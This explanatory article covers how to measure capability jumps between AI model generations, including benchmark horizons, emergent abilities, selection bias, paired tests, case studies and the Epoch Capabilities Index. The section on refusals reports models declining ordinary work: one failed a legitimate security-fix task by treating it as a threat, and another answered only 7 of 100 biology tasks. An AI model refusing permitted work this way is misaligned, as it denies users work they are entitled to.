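Context affects how long people take as well as how models perform. METR compares the people it hires to a new employee or a freelancer, who needs longer than someone who knows the project. An OpenAI researcher might need 16 minutes for a change to familiar code that would take one of METR's contractors an hour. The task would then count as 16 minutes in one study and an hour in the other, even if the model did the same thing in both. Suppose insiders are four times as fast and impossible tasks shorten the horizon by another factor of four. Together, these effects would explain a factor of 16 in the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about two unexplained. Both factors of four are guesses, but neither is unreasonable.

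Grading probably explains some of the rest. METR scores its tasks automatically, but a researcher who delegates a job wants usable work, which is closer to the standard Hong applied at Epoch AI.

For someone who wants to delegate work, these differences don't excuse a model's failures, because vague requests, missing files and demanding colleagues are part of the job. Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over nine-hour jobs. But METR makes much the same point on its page, warning that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work. The charts are accurate enough about the tasks they cover, but it is a mistake to read them as forecasts of how well a model will do office work.

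Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. A constant difference in human times or grading can't explain this, because it would cancel out of the growth rate, just as it does in METR's doubling time. But a change in the tasks people delegate could explain it. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers give better agents vaguer and more difficult three-hour jobs, success on three-hour jobs will rise slowly even while the agents improve quickly. Four months is also a short period for a trend. The slower growth may be real, and it deserves more weight than the size of the gap, but to test it, OpenAI would need to rerun a fixed set of internal tasks on each new model.

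Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with Naam's account. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says humans remain involved even as AI automates some components. But an agent with a short 80% horizon can still be useful on longer tasks. For example, if an agent succeeds 46% of the time on a job that takes a person three hours, trying the agent first saves about an hour per job on average when checking its work takes 20 minutes, but loses time when checking takes 90 minutes.

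A firm can avoid much of this argument by measuring its own work. The lawyers with the leases could take 60 past jobs with known working times, give the model each request exactly as it first arrived, and have a colleague judge the results. Invented results from one attempt per job might be:

| Time the firm's own staff took | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
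| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 13 of 20 | 41% to 85% |
| 2 to 8 hours | 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |

Even without a fitted curve, the model clearly does better on the shortest jobs than on the longest. If the firm requires a success rate of 50%, the short jobs qualify and the long ones probably don't. For jobs of 30 minutes to 2 hours, 20 attempts are too few to tell whether the model meets that requirement, so the firm should choose its next 40 jobs from that range.

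## Designing a comparison that would show a step change between generations

The law firm has tested one model on 60 past jobs and knows roughly what it can do. When the next version comes out, the firm can run the same jobs on it, and the new model will probably complete more of them. The partners will then want to know whether the new model can do work the old one couldn't, or only does the same work more reliably.

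### What counts as a step change

A task shows a step change between model generations if the old model's chance of success is near zero, say below 20%, and the new model's reaches the reliability threshold under the same conditions. A rise from 60% to 90% may be more useful to a user, but it isn't a step change, because the old model could already do the task more often than not.

A step change on a kind of task requires the model to go from rarely succeeding to reliably succeeding on most instances, and an average success rate can't show whether that happened. Suppose the success rate on leases with ten amendments rises from 10% to 50%. The new model might get half of the leases right every time, which would be a step change on many of them, or it might get each lease right only half the time, which wouldn't be a step change on any.

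An overall scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index has no success rate to compare, so a step change on it can only mean a gain well above the trend. If the best score usually rises by 2 to 4 points per release, a gain of 10 points stands out. Such a gain could come from training aimed at the benchmarks that developers publicize. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one scale to many benchmarks, tested for this by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores with ten on which they had not. It found no statistically significant difference, though a test with 19 benchmarks could miss a small effect. A jump on the overall scale also doesn't imply a step change on any task, since many small gains can produce it.

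Steady progress can look like a step change when it crosses a threshold of usefulness. Suppose four generations of a model succeed at a job 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a firm needs 85%. The firm ignores the first three and uses the fourth every day. Its behaviour changes abruptly, although the model improved by the same ten points each time. Ethan Mollick's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, compares this to digital cameras, which were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a Polaroid's and then took over the market within a couple of years. Willison's description of the November 2025 models as incremental improvements that crossed a line fits the same pattern. A tester comparing a new model with an old one can check for this pattern by also running the old one's predecessor. If success rose from 60% to 75% to 90% across the three, the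 latest release continued a steady trend.

### How small gains produce a large jump

A model can go from failing a long task to completing it by becoming only slightly better at each step. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^50.

| Success per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
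| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, raising per-step success from 95% to 99% raises success on the whole task from 8% to 61%. Someone checking individual steps would hardly notice the difference, but someone who sees only finished jobs would say the old model couldn't do this work and the new one usually can.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a faultless run falls to s. That number is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the model's accuracy per step. For s = 50%, it is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

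They also tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and had it keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, later answers got worse. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided it.

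The steps of a real task are not independent. One error can cause others, which makes a long task harder than a formula that assumes independence would predict, while a model that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better than the formula predicts. A new generation's success rate might jump from 8% to 61% because it makes fewer mistakes or because it recovers from them more often. To find out which, a tester has to record where each attempt first went wrong and what the model did next.

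### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers comparing small and large models of the same family argued about sudden jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

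The best-known reply is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right, so if a model gets each digit right with probability p, its accuracy on L-digit answers is roughly p^L. As p rises smoothly, accuracy therefore seems to stay flat for a long stretch and then leap, as in the 50-step task. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by how far they were from the correct ones, the improvement looked gradual. They also ran more test questions, which showed that the small models scored slightly above chance rather than zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

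Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers could hide gradual gains. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't need long answers. But classification is also scored all-or-nothing, so a model may give the right option more and more probability and still score zero until that option becomes the most probable. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored Google's LaMDA model on those probabilities, its jumps disappeared.

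Later experiments found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also scored multiple-choice tests on probabilities, and performance still rose sharply only after the model's training loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly retrained a small Qwen model 80 times, changing only the random starting values. With one mixture of training data, some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format and others stayed near zero. A model three times the size learned it consistently. The chance that a training run acquires an ability can therefore rise smoothly, although each run either acquires it or doesn't.

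Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that small models abruptly gained the ability to continue a repeated sequence during training. The jump came at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. It happened when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability.

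*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, presents the suddenness of leaps in ability as contested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. The evidence suggests that many of the early examples resulted from how tasks were scored, but that small models do acquire some abilities abruptly. This evidence can't show whether a particular commercial release is a step change, because a new generation usually differs from the last in its data and later training as well as its size.

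All-or-nothing scoring is often right for users. A lawyer who needs all eleven changed clauses can't use a list of ten. If the old model usually found ten and the new one finds all eleven, the lawyer can report a step change on the task, as long as the report also gives the average number of clauses found, so readers can see that the underlying ability improved by much less.

### Keeping an impossibility list

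Mollick recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can "definitely not do today but which it can almost do", such as writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery, and trying them all again when a new model comes out. Willison (2024) quoted this advice on his blog. He had run out of his own examples by the time he asked the laboratories for some.

Tasks the older model can almost complete are good for this comparison, because results on tasks far beyond it are little guide to the next version. But "almost" has two meanings, which lead to very different lists of tasks. The model may fail every time by a small margin, such as by always missing the same clause in a lease, or it may succeed on one try in three. Only the first kind of task can show a step change, and one failure isn't enough to tell which kind a task is.

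Mollick had once tried using GPT-4 to transcribe data from old documents, with bad results. In mid-2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned an old PDF into graphs almost flawlessly, and he concluded that they had crossed a threshold. He also asked three models about a passage in *Hamlet* that hints at an obscene name for a flower, and only Claude 3.5 interpreted the hint correctly. The tasks are well chosen, but he reports no repeated attempts, so readers can't tell whether the other models would have succeeded on a second try.

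Lists also become outdated. An update to the harness may make a listed task easy, and testers may then wrongly credit the next model with the improvement. Each entry should therefore include the full request, the files, the harness, the budget, the date and the result of every attempt. Developers also retire models on published schedules, so a tester should run the old model and save its output while it is still available.

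Once a list of tasks is public, the tasks can leak into training data, and a new model may succeed because it has seen them. In one well-known informal test, Willison asks language models to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. He responds to suspicions of cheating in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), arguing that a lab would get caught because he would try other animals on other vehicles.

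*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested whether models draw the famous pelican on a bicycle better than similar combinations. Seven models drew each of 48 pairings of eight animals and six vehicles three times. A model judge rated the 1,008 drawings, and pelicans on bicycles came 42nd. After adjusting for the difficulty of each animal and vehicle, Castillo found that no model was significantly better at the famous combination than at the others. This is only weak evidence against leakage, since the margins of error were about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The test also can't detect whether a laboratory trained on drawings of this type in general. But the owner of any task list can use the same method by keeping some variants private. If a new model succeeds only on the published version, it has probably learned that version.

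### Improvement that comes from selection

The most misleading mistake with an impossibility list is adding tasks after a single failure, because an honest retest can then show improvement even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a user has 40 tasks, each of which a model solves 30% of the time. On a single try, the model fails about 28, and the user lists these as impossible. If the user then retries those 28 on a supposedly new model that is actually the same one, it solves about 8 of them.

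The user would have seen the mistake by retesting all 40 tasks. The expected results, rounded to whole tasks, are:

| First try | Solved on the second try | Failed on the second try |
|---|---|---|
| 12 solved | 4 | 8 |
| 28 failed | 8 | 20 |

About 8 tasks appear to improve and about 8 appear to get worse, but someone who retests only the failures sees just the apparent improvements. Among 1,000 such tasks, a laboratory looking for prompts that "failed on the old model and work on the new one" would find about 210, even though the new model is no better.

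Ten attempts per task remove most of this error. A model with a 30% chance of success fails ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so only about one of the 40 tasks would stay on the list. The tester should then run the old model again and use only the new results for the comparison, because the runs that put a task on the list make the old model look worse than it is.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar pattern in a preregistered study of small models, which asked each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Of the questions Llama 3 nearly always got wrong, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Of those Llama 3 nearly always got right, Llama 3.1 did worse on 105 and better on none. Part of this is the same selection effect, which Cacioli calls regression toward the middle. That effect can't explain all of the changes, because results got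 worse overall in physics but improved in law, economics and psychology.

A tester who picks tasks because one model fails them introduces another bias, which repeated runs don't remove. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) built tests out of questions that a chosen model got wrong. Models based on the same pretrained model as the chosen one never rose in the ranking on those tests, and sometimes fell. A list built from Claude's failures may likewise favor the next GPT, which has different weak spots. Benchmark designers do something similar when they drop questions that enough existing models can answer, a practice that *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) documents. Such a list can still show that the new model does things the old one can't, but not which model is better overall. To compare them overall, the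 tester should add tasks chosen without regard to either model's results, such as a random sample of past jobs.

### What a convincing example needs

A tester who wants to persuade a sceptic should choose the tasks, the graders and the success rates that would count as a step change before seeing the new model. Otherwise the tester can too easily keep only the tasks that turned out well. The choice of tasks can greatly affect the result even when nobody intends to mislead. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* cites a study of models descended from Llama and Qwen that were nearly tied on two benchmarks. Sorting the questions by two of their features produced groups on which one family or the other led by 6 to 11 points.

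Both models need the same harness, instructions and budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step. If only the new model gets such an instruction, the instruction may be what caused the jump. Even a shared harness can favour the model it was built around, so the tester should repeat the comparison in a second harness.

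Single attempts are too unreliable for judging individual tasks. For the two Llama models, Cacioli also compared the results of single attempts with those of ten attempts. Comparing single attempts missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions on which the success rate had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions on which the result seemed to change in single attempts, 83 (25%) had no reliable change in success rate.

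Comparing the old model with itself also helps. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test on two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. A step change found in such a test would indicate a fault in the method.

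Testing several varied instances, such as the close variants of the lease described earlier, shows whether the result holds for that kind of task. Publishing the transcripts lets others check for cheating, hints and grading errors. The transcripts should include failed runs, because readers who see only the successes can't judge how typical they are.

Finally, the tester should report what got worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and changed nothing but the model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three of their benchmarks:

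| Benchmark | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

Shuffling the two models' results at random produced no changes under the same rule, so the losses are almost certainly real. A company whose work resembles the tasks in the last column could get worse results by upgrading to a model that is better on average.

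Xu and Wu also published every response, so others can regrade them. This matters because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict grading, but only 0.04 points lower when the grader ignored small differences in format. Someone who saw only the strict score might conclude that the new model had become worse at understanding instructions.

### Twenty attempts with each model

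Suppose the tester has done all this for one lease with ten amendments. The old model fails all 20 attempts and the new one succeeds in 18 of 20. The two-sided 95% intervals are 0 to 17% for the old model and 68 to 99% for the new one. (The one-sided method used earlier would give a slightly lower upper limit for the old model.) Even if the true rates were 17% and 68%, the old model would usually fail the task and the new one would usually complete it. A model with a 30% chance of success would fail all 20 attempts less than once in 1,000 such tests.

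The result is still not enough to claim 80% reliability, since the new model's true rate could be as low as 68%. To support that claim, the model would have to succeed in all 20 attempts, which gives an interval of 83 to 100%. Five attempts per model would be much too few. If the old model succeeded in 0 of 5 and the new one in 4 of 5, the old model's true rate could be as high as 52% and the new one's as low as 28%.

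Twenty attempts at one lease show a step change only on that lease. One attempt at each of 20 leases drawn at random could produce the same counts and would support a claim about the average for leases of this kind, but it wouldn't show which leases the new model can handle reliably. To find that out, a tester needs repeated attempts at each of several leases, perhaps 20 attempts at each of ten, or 400 runs for the two models together.

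### Comparing two models task by task

With a larger and more mixed set of tasks, most will not show a step change, and the tester first wants to know whether the new model is better at all. Suppose both models try the same 60 tasks once each:

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 30 | 1 |
| Old model fails | 11 | 18 |

The old model solves 31 tasks and the new one solves 41. The 48 tasks on which they get the same result don't show which is better. Of the other 12, the new model solves 11 and the old model solves 1. If neither model were better, each of these 12 results would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, is 2 × (12 + 1) / 2^12, or 0.006, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

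This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends mid-p, a slightly less cautious version, for small pass-or-fail tests. Mid-p gives 0.003 here.

Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive because both models face the same easy and hard tasks. If the tester treated 31 of 60 and 41 of 60 as results on different tasks, the 17-point gain would have a 95% interval of about −1 to 34, which includes zero. With pairing, the interval is about 6 to 27. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the extra precision "free" and recommends pairing wherever possible. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, an unpaired test would typically need about twice as many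 questions as a paired one. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the reported size.

To estimate one model's success rate, it is usually better to add new tasks than to repeat old ones, because tasks vary so much in difficulty. A paired comparison cancels out much of that variation, which makes repeated runs more useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, and extra runs reduce this noise. In one example, two versions of a model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference between them was indistinguishable from noise without pairing, borderline with pairing, and very clear when Wang also averaged the results over five consecutive training checkpoints.

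The 60-task result shows that the new model is better on tasks like these, but it doesn't show a step change on any particular task. Only the new model solved 11 of the tasks, but the old model may have failed some of those by chance. The tester can run each of the 11 another 20 times on each model. If the old model never solves four of them and the new model solves each of those four at least 18 times, those four are step changes, and the others are probably gains in reliability. If all four involve scanned documents, the next test should use new scanned documents, since the tester noticed that pattern only after seeing the results.

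A typical launch announcement might report that a new model scores 73% on a 500-task benchmark and the old one 70%. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −3 to 9 points, so sampling error alone could explain the gap. The true uncertainty may be larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research that found typical reported standard errors to be 40 to 60% too small.

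Task-by-task results might show whether the 3-point gain reflects more than chance, but announcements rarely include them. If the new model solved 25 tasks that the old one failed, and the old one solved 10 that the new one failed, the gain would be hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.02). If those counts were 65 and 50, the gain would still be 3 points, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.19).

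Even a real gain of 3 points on a 500-task benchmark could mean that the model went from never completing 15 of the tasks to always completing them, or that it became 10 percentage points more likely to complete each of 150 tasks. A user with a job like one of the 15 would see a step change in the first case, but nobody would in the second, although the score would be the same.

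## What published examples show about recent model generations

Developers seldom publish results task by task, so most public evidence for a step change consists of single impressive examples. Some come close to what Willison asked the laboratories for, which was a task that the previous model failed and the new one can complete. Such examples are more convincing if both models attempted the same task under the same conditions, several times, and on more than one instance of it.

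### A C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. The agents worked in parallel on the same code, without a person actively guiding them. The project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build the core of the Linux operating system (version 6.9) for three kinds of processor.

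Carlini says that previous Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, though that compiler still couldn't compile some software. If he is right, this kind of project went from nearly impossible to possible within a few releases.

Compiling Linux is a demanding test that a compiler is unlikely to pass by luck. Willison (2026) also reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. So the success is real, but one success shows only that Opus 4.6 can write such a compiler at least sometimes.

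The harness makes the comparison with Opus 4.5 harder to interpret. Carlini presents the team of agents as a new approach that greatly expands what agents can do, so some of the improvement may come from the team rather than the model. A fair test would give Opus 4.5 the same 16 agents and $20,000, but twenty such runs with each model would cost $800,000. A cheaper test would save the project at the point where Opus 4.5 gets stuck and have each model continue from there several times. If Opus 4.5 stayed stuck every time and Opus 4.6 nearly always got past, that would be a step change. Carlini's account makes a step change plausible but doesn't include a test that measures it.

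A less famous test kept conditions much closer to constant. Seconds_0 (2026), a pseudonymous developer, gave Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same task of writing a JavaScript engine in C from scratch, without porting an existing one. Each had eight hours, plus one to finish up, on its own cloud machine. The score was the share of 91,280 official test cases that the engine passed, with safeguards against cheating. Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 88.9%.

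With so many test cases, the score for each engine is very precise. But each model wrote only one engine, and a single bad design decision could make thousands of cases fail together, so Opus 4.7 might win if the comparison were repeated. Seconds_0 controlled the conditions and Carlini chose a task that older models had struggled with, but neither repeated the work often enough to estimate a success rate.

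### Working exploits for Firefox

The largest difference in success counts comes from security testing. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Anthropic then tested whether the model could turn such flaws into working exploits, in an environment with weaker defences than a real browser. Several hundred attempts from different starting points cost about $4,000, and two succeeded.

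In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the resulting evaluation, reports that the model received 50 categories of crashes, so it was not tested on the same flaw repeatedly.

Opus 4.6 clearly meets the first half of the definition of a step change. If "several hundred" means 300, its success rate was 0.7%, and the top of the 95% interval is only about 2.4%. Whether Mythos Preview meets the second half depends on how many attempts it made, which was at least 210, counting partial successes. With 181 successes, it meets a 50% threshold if it made at most 362 attempts, and an 80% threshold only if it made at most 226. If it made five attempts at each of the 50 categories, for example, its success rate was 72% over 250 attempts.

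The selection effect described earlier can't explain the difference, because Anthropic didn't pick these flaws for having defeated Opus 4.6. A larger budget might have helped the older model, but to close the gap it would have had to raise the success rate many times over. The results are therefore strong evidence that exploit development went from rare to common between the two models, at least in the weakened environment. Without a count of successes for each category, we can't tell whether the 181 successes are spread across most of the 50 categories or come mainly from a few flaws that the model exploited repeatedly.

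Another comparison used 41 fixed environments, with three trials of each. Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave all the transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results. Every model completed the early stages, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further. The published ranking uses each model's best result, so it measures how far a model can get, not how reliably.

### Famous theorems and a trick question

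When a model solves a mathematical problem that has been open for 80 years, it succeeds where people failed, but earlier models might have solved it too. They may never have tried it, or may have tried once with a small budget. The solution shows a new ability only if earlier models made a comparable attempt and failed.

Because of the same selection effect, even a documented failure by an earlier model may be only weak evidence that the newer model is better. If two equally good models each attempt 1,000 open problems once, with a 1% chance of solving each problem, the newer model will solve about ten. There is about a 90% chance that the older model failed all ten of those.

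The laboratory can check this by rerunning both models on the ten problems many times without internet access. Both models' training data ends before the solutions came out, so neither can have memorised them. If the new model solves a problem in most runs and the old one never does, the old model's failure was not bad luck.

Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is a rare example of a famous task that Anthropic's agents have completed twice. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer can check line by line, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic built such a proof in 30 hours with the November models. The second attempt was nearly nine times as fast, but both succeeded, so the speedup isn't a large change in what the agents can prove. The first proof was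 also public by then, and agents that can consult a finished proof have a much easier job.

A trick question comes closer to what Willison wanted. A developer's blog post from June 2026, *Claude Fable 5*, compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.8 on ten small tasks, running each task three times with strict pass-or-fail grading. One task is a twist on the puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, meant to catch anyone who recognises the original and doesn't read the question. Fable 5 got it right all three times, and Opus 4.8 got it wrong all three times.

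| Tasks | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The bat-and-ball puzzle | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Five others, including a bug fix and exact arithmetic | 3 of 3 on each | 2 of 3 on each |
| The remaining four | 3 of 3 on each | 3 of 3 on each |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on six tasks and worse on none. If neither model were better, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so Fable 5 is probably more reliable on tasks like these. The bat-and-ball result is weaker evidence because Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of its 30 attempts, and a model with that success rate on every task would still fail all three attempts on at least one of the ten tasks about 17% of the time.

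The puzzle is still a good candidate for a step change, because anyone can test it further for a few cents. Twenty runs on each model, with different objects and prices, would show whether Opus 4.8 always gets it wrong. A step change on this kind of trick question would matter less than one on building a compiler, but it would be much easier to establish.

### Refusals that look like inability

Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, also runs each task on its benchmark three times. In one task, the model must fix the problems listed in a document written like a security tester's report. Fable 5 failed all three attempts, while its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem.

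Ruby on Rails attributes Fable 5.1's success to its being less likely than Fable 5 to mistake a security task for a security problem. Fable 5 may therefore have been able to fix the problems all along. So although the result looks like a step change, with the older model repeatedly failing the same task, it is almost no evidence that Fable 5.1 is a better programmer.

Refusals can also hide an improvement. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran 10,552 attempts at biological tasks and found that refusals were the dominant trend. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio noticed better reasoning in some of the answers but found it hard to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically, because the two had answered different sets of tasks. If a model answers only the seven most harmless questions, and those are also the easiest, a high success rate on them is weak evidence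 that it can do the rest. A tester can compare both models on those seven tasks, but seven are too few to detect anything but a huge difference.

### Working faster and working longer

In a METR pilot, people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others did with Opus 4.6 in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR assigned the models at random and gave everyone the same script, which avoided Willison's problem of giving the newer model different work from the older one. The pilot is a better experiment than most of these examples, but it measured how fast people worked with each model rather than which tasks each model could complete.

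People using Opus 4.6 could reach the level that METR used for the comparison, since it was their own result. The pilot can therefore show a gain in speed but not a step change. To show a step change, METR would need a target that the Opus group almost never reaches, such as making the script run twice as fast as its best version. A person can also make up for a weaker model by spotting its mistakes, which narrows the difference between the models.

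The 1.8 figure also depends on when measurement stops. If the Opus group had made nearly all its progress in the first five hours, people with Fable 5 would have reached that point only slightly sooner. A graph of both groups' progress is more informative than the ratio. Everyone also worked on the same script, so a different research task could give a quite different speed-up, even with the same two models and people.

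Users also report that newer models can work unsupervised for longer. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cognition, the earlier Opus model scored around 10% on the hardest part of Cognition's coding benchmark, and Fable 5 scored about 30%. Cognition's staff first suspected a bug, but they came to believe the result because it matched their own experience with the model, which included leaving it to work overnight and finding eight hours of real progress in the morning.

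Tripling the score is impressive, but 30% is not dependable success, and on average these tasks were still below the 50% threshold. Some individual tasks may have gone from never being completed to always being completed, which Cognition could show by listing them. Anthropic sells the model and chooses which customers' stories to publish.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The previous best was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark.

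The method is the exam formula from earlier, applied to whole benchmarks. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets it out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the original study these were 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. The other pairs don't need to exist. If model X has taken only an easy test and model Z only a hard one, the two can still be compared through models that took both.

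The fitted numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI has to choose both. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Points are not percentages, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 doesn't mean that it is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

How much a gain of five points changes a benchmark score depends on the benchmark. If α is 0.1 per point, the formula gives:

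| Difficulty of the benchmark | Score of a model at 169 | Score of a model at 174 |
|---|---|---|
| 147 (easy for both) | 90% | 94% |
| 169 | 50% | 62% |
| 199 (hard for both) | 5% | 8% |

Someone who looks only at the first or last row would hardly notice the new model.

The formula also gives the number of points needed for a step change. Going from 20% success to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. That requires ln(16) / α points, or 28 points when α is 0.1, which is two years of progress at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. But α is larger when the tasks are all about equally hard, because they come within reach at about the same time. If α is 0.5, fewer than six points are enough. A five-point rise in the index can therefore accompany a step change on a few narrow kinds of task and barely visible gains on most others.

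The ranking of models seems fairly reliable. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar formula to a separate collection of results and ranked 74 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The exact scores are less certain. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier breakdown by Lee, gave Astra 166 points, three fewer than it had in November. The scores probably differ because Epoch keeps adding results and refitting the scale, which can change a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. Scores at the top of the scale are also uncertain because they depend on the newest benchmarks, which best separate the strongest models. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so according to the original study, its method is likely to overestimate their difficulty.

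A single number also doesn't show differences between fields. In the same breakdown, Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering (164 to 167). A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

### Fable 5.2 by several measures

Fable 5.1 came out about ten weeks before Fable 5.2, and Lee gave it 164 points. Fable 5.2 gained about seven points, even after allowing three for changes in the scale. The usual rate would have produced a gain of fewer than three points in that time.

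A model that beats the earlier trend could be a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly the company's models, including unreleased ones, are improving. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) summarises the result as about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. At twice the earlier pace, every new release would beat the old trend even if none was a one-off jump.

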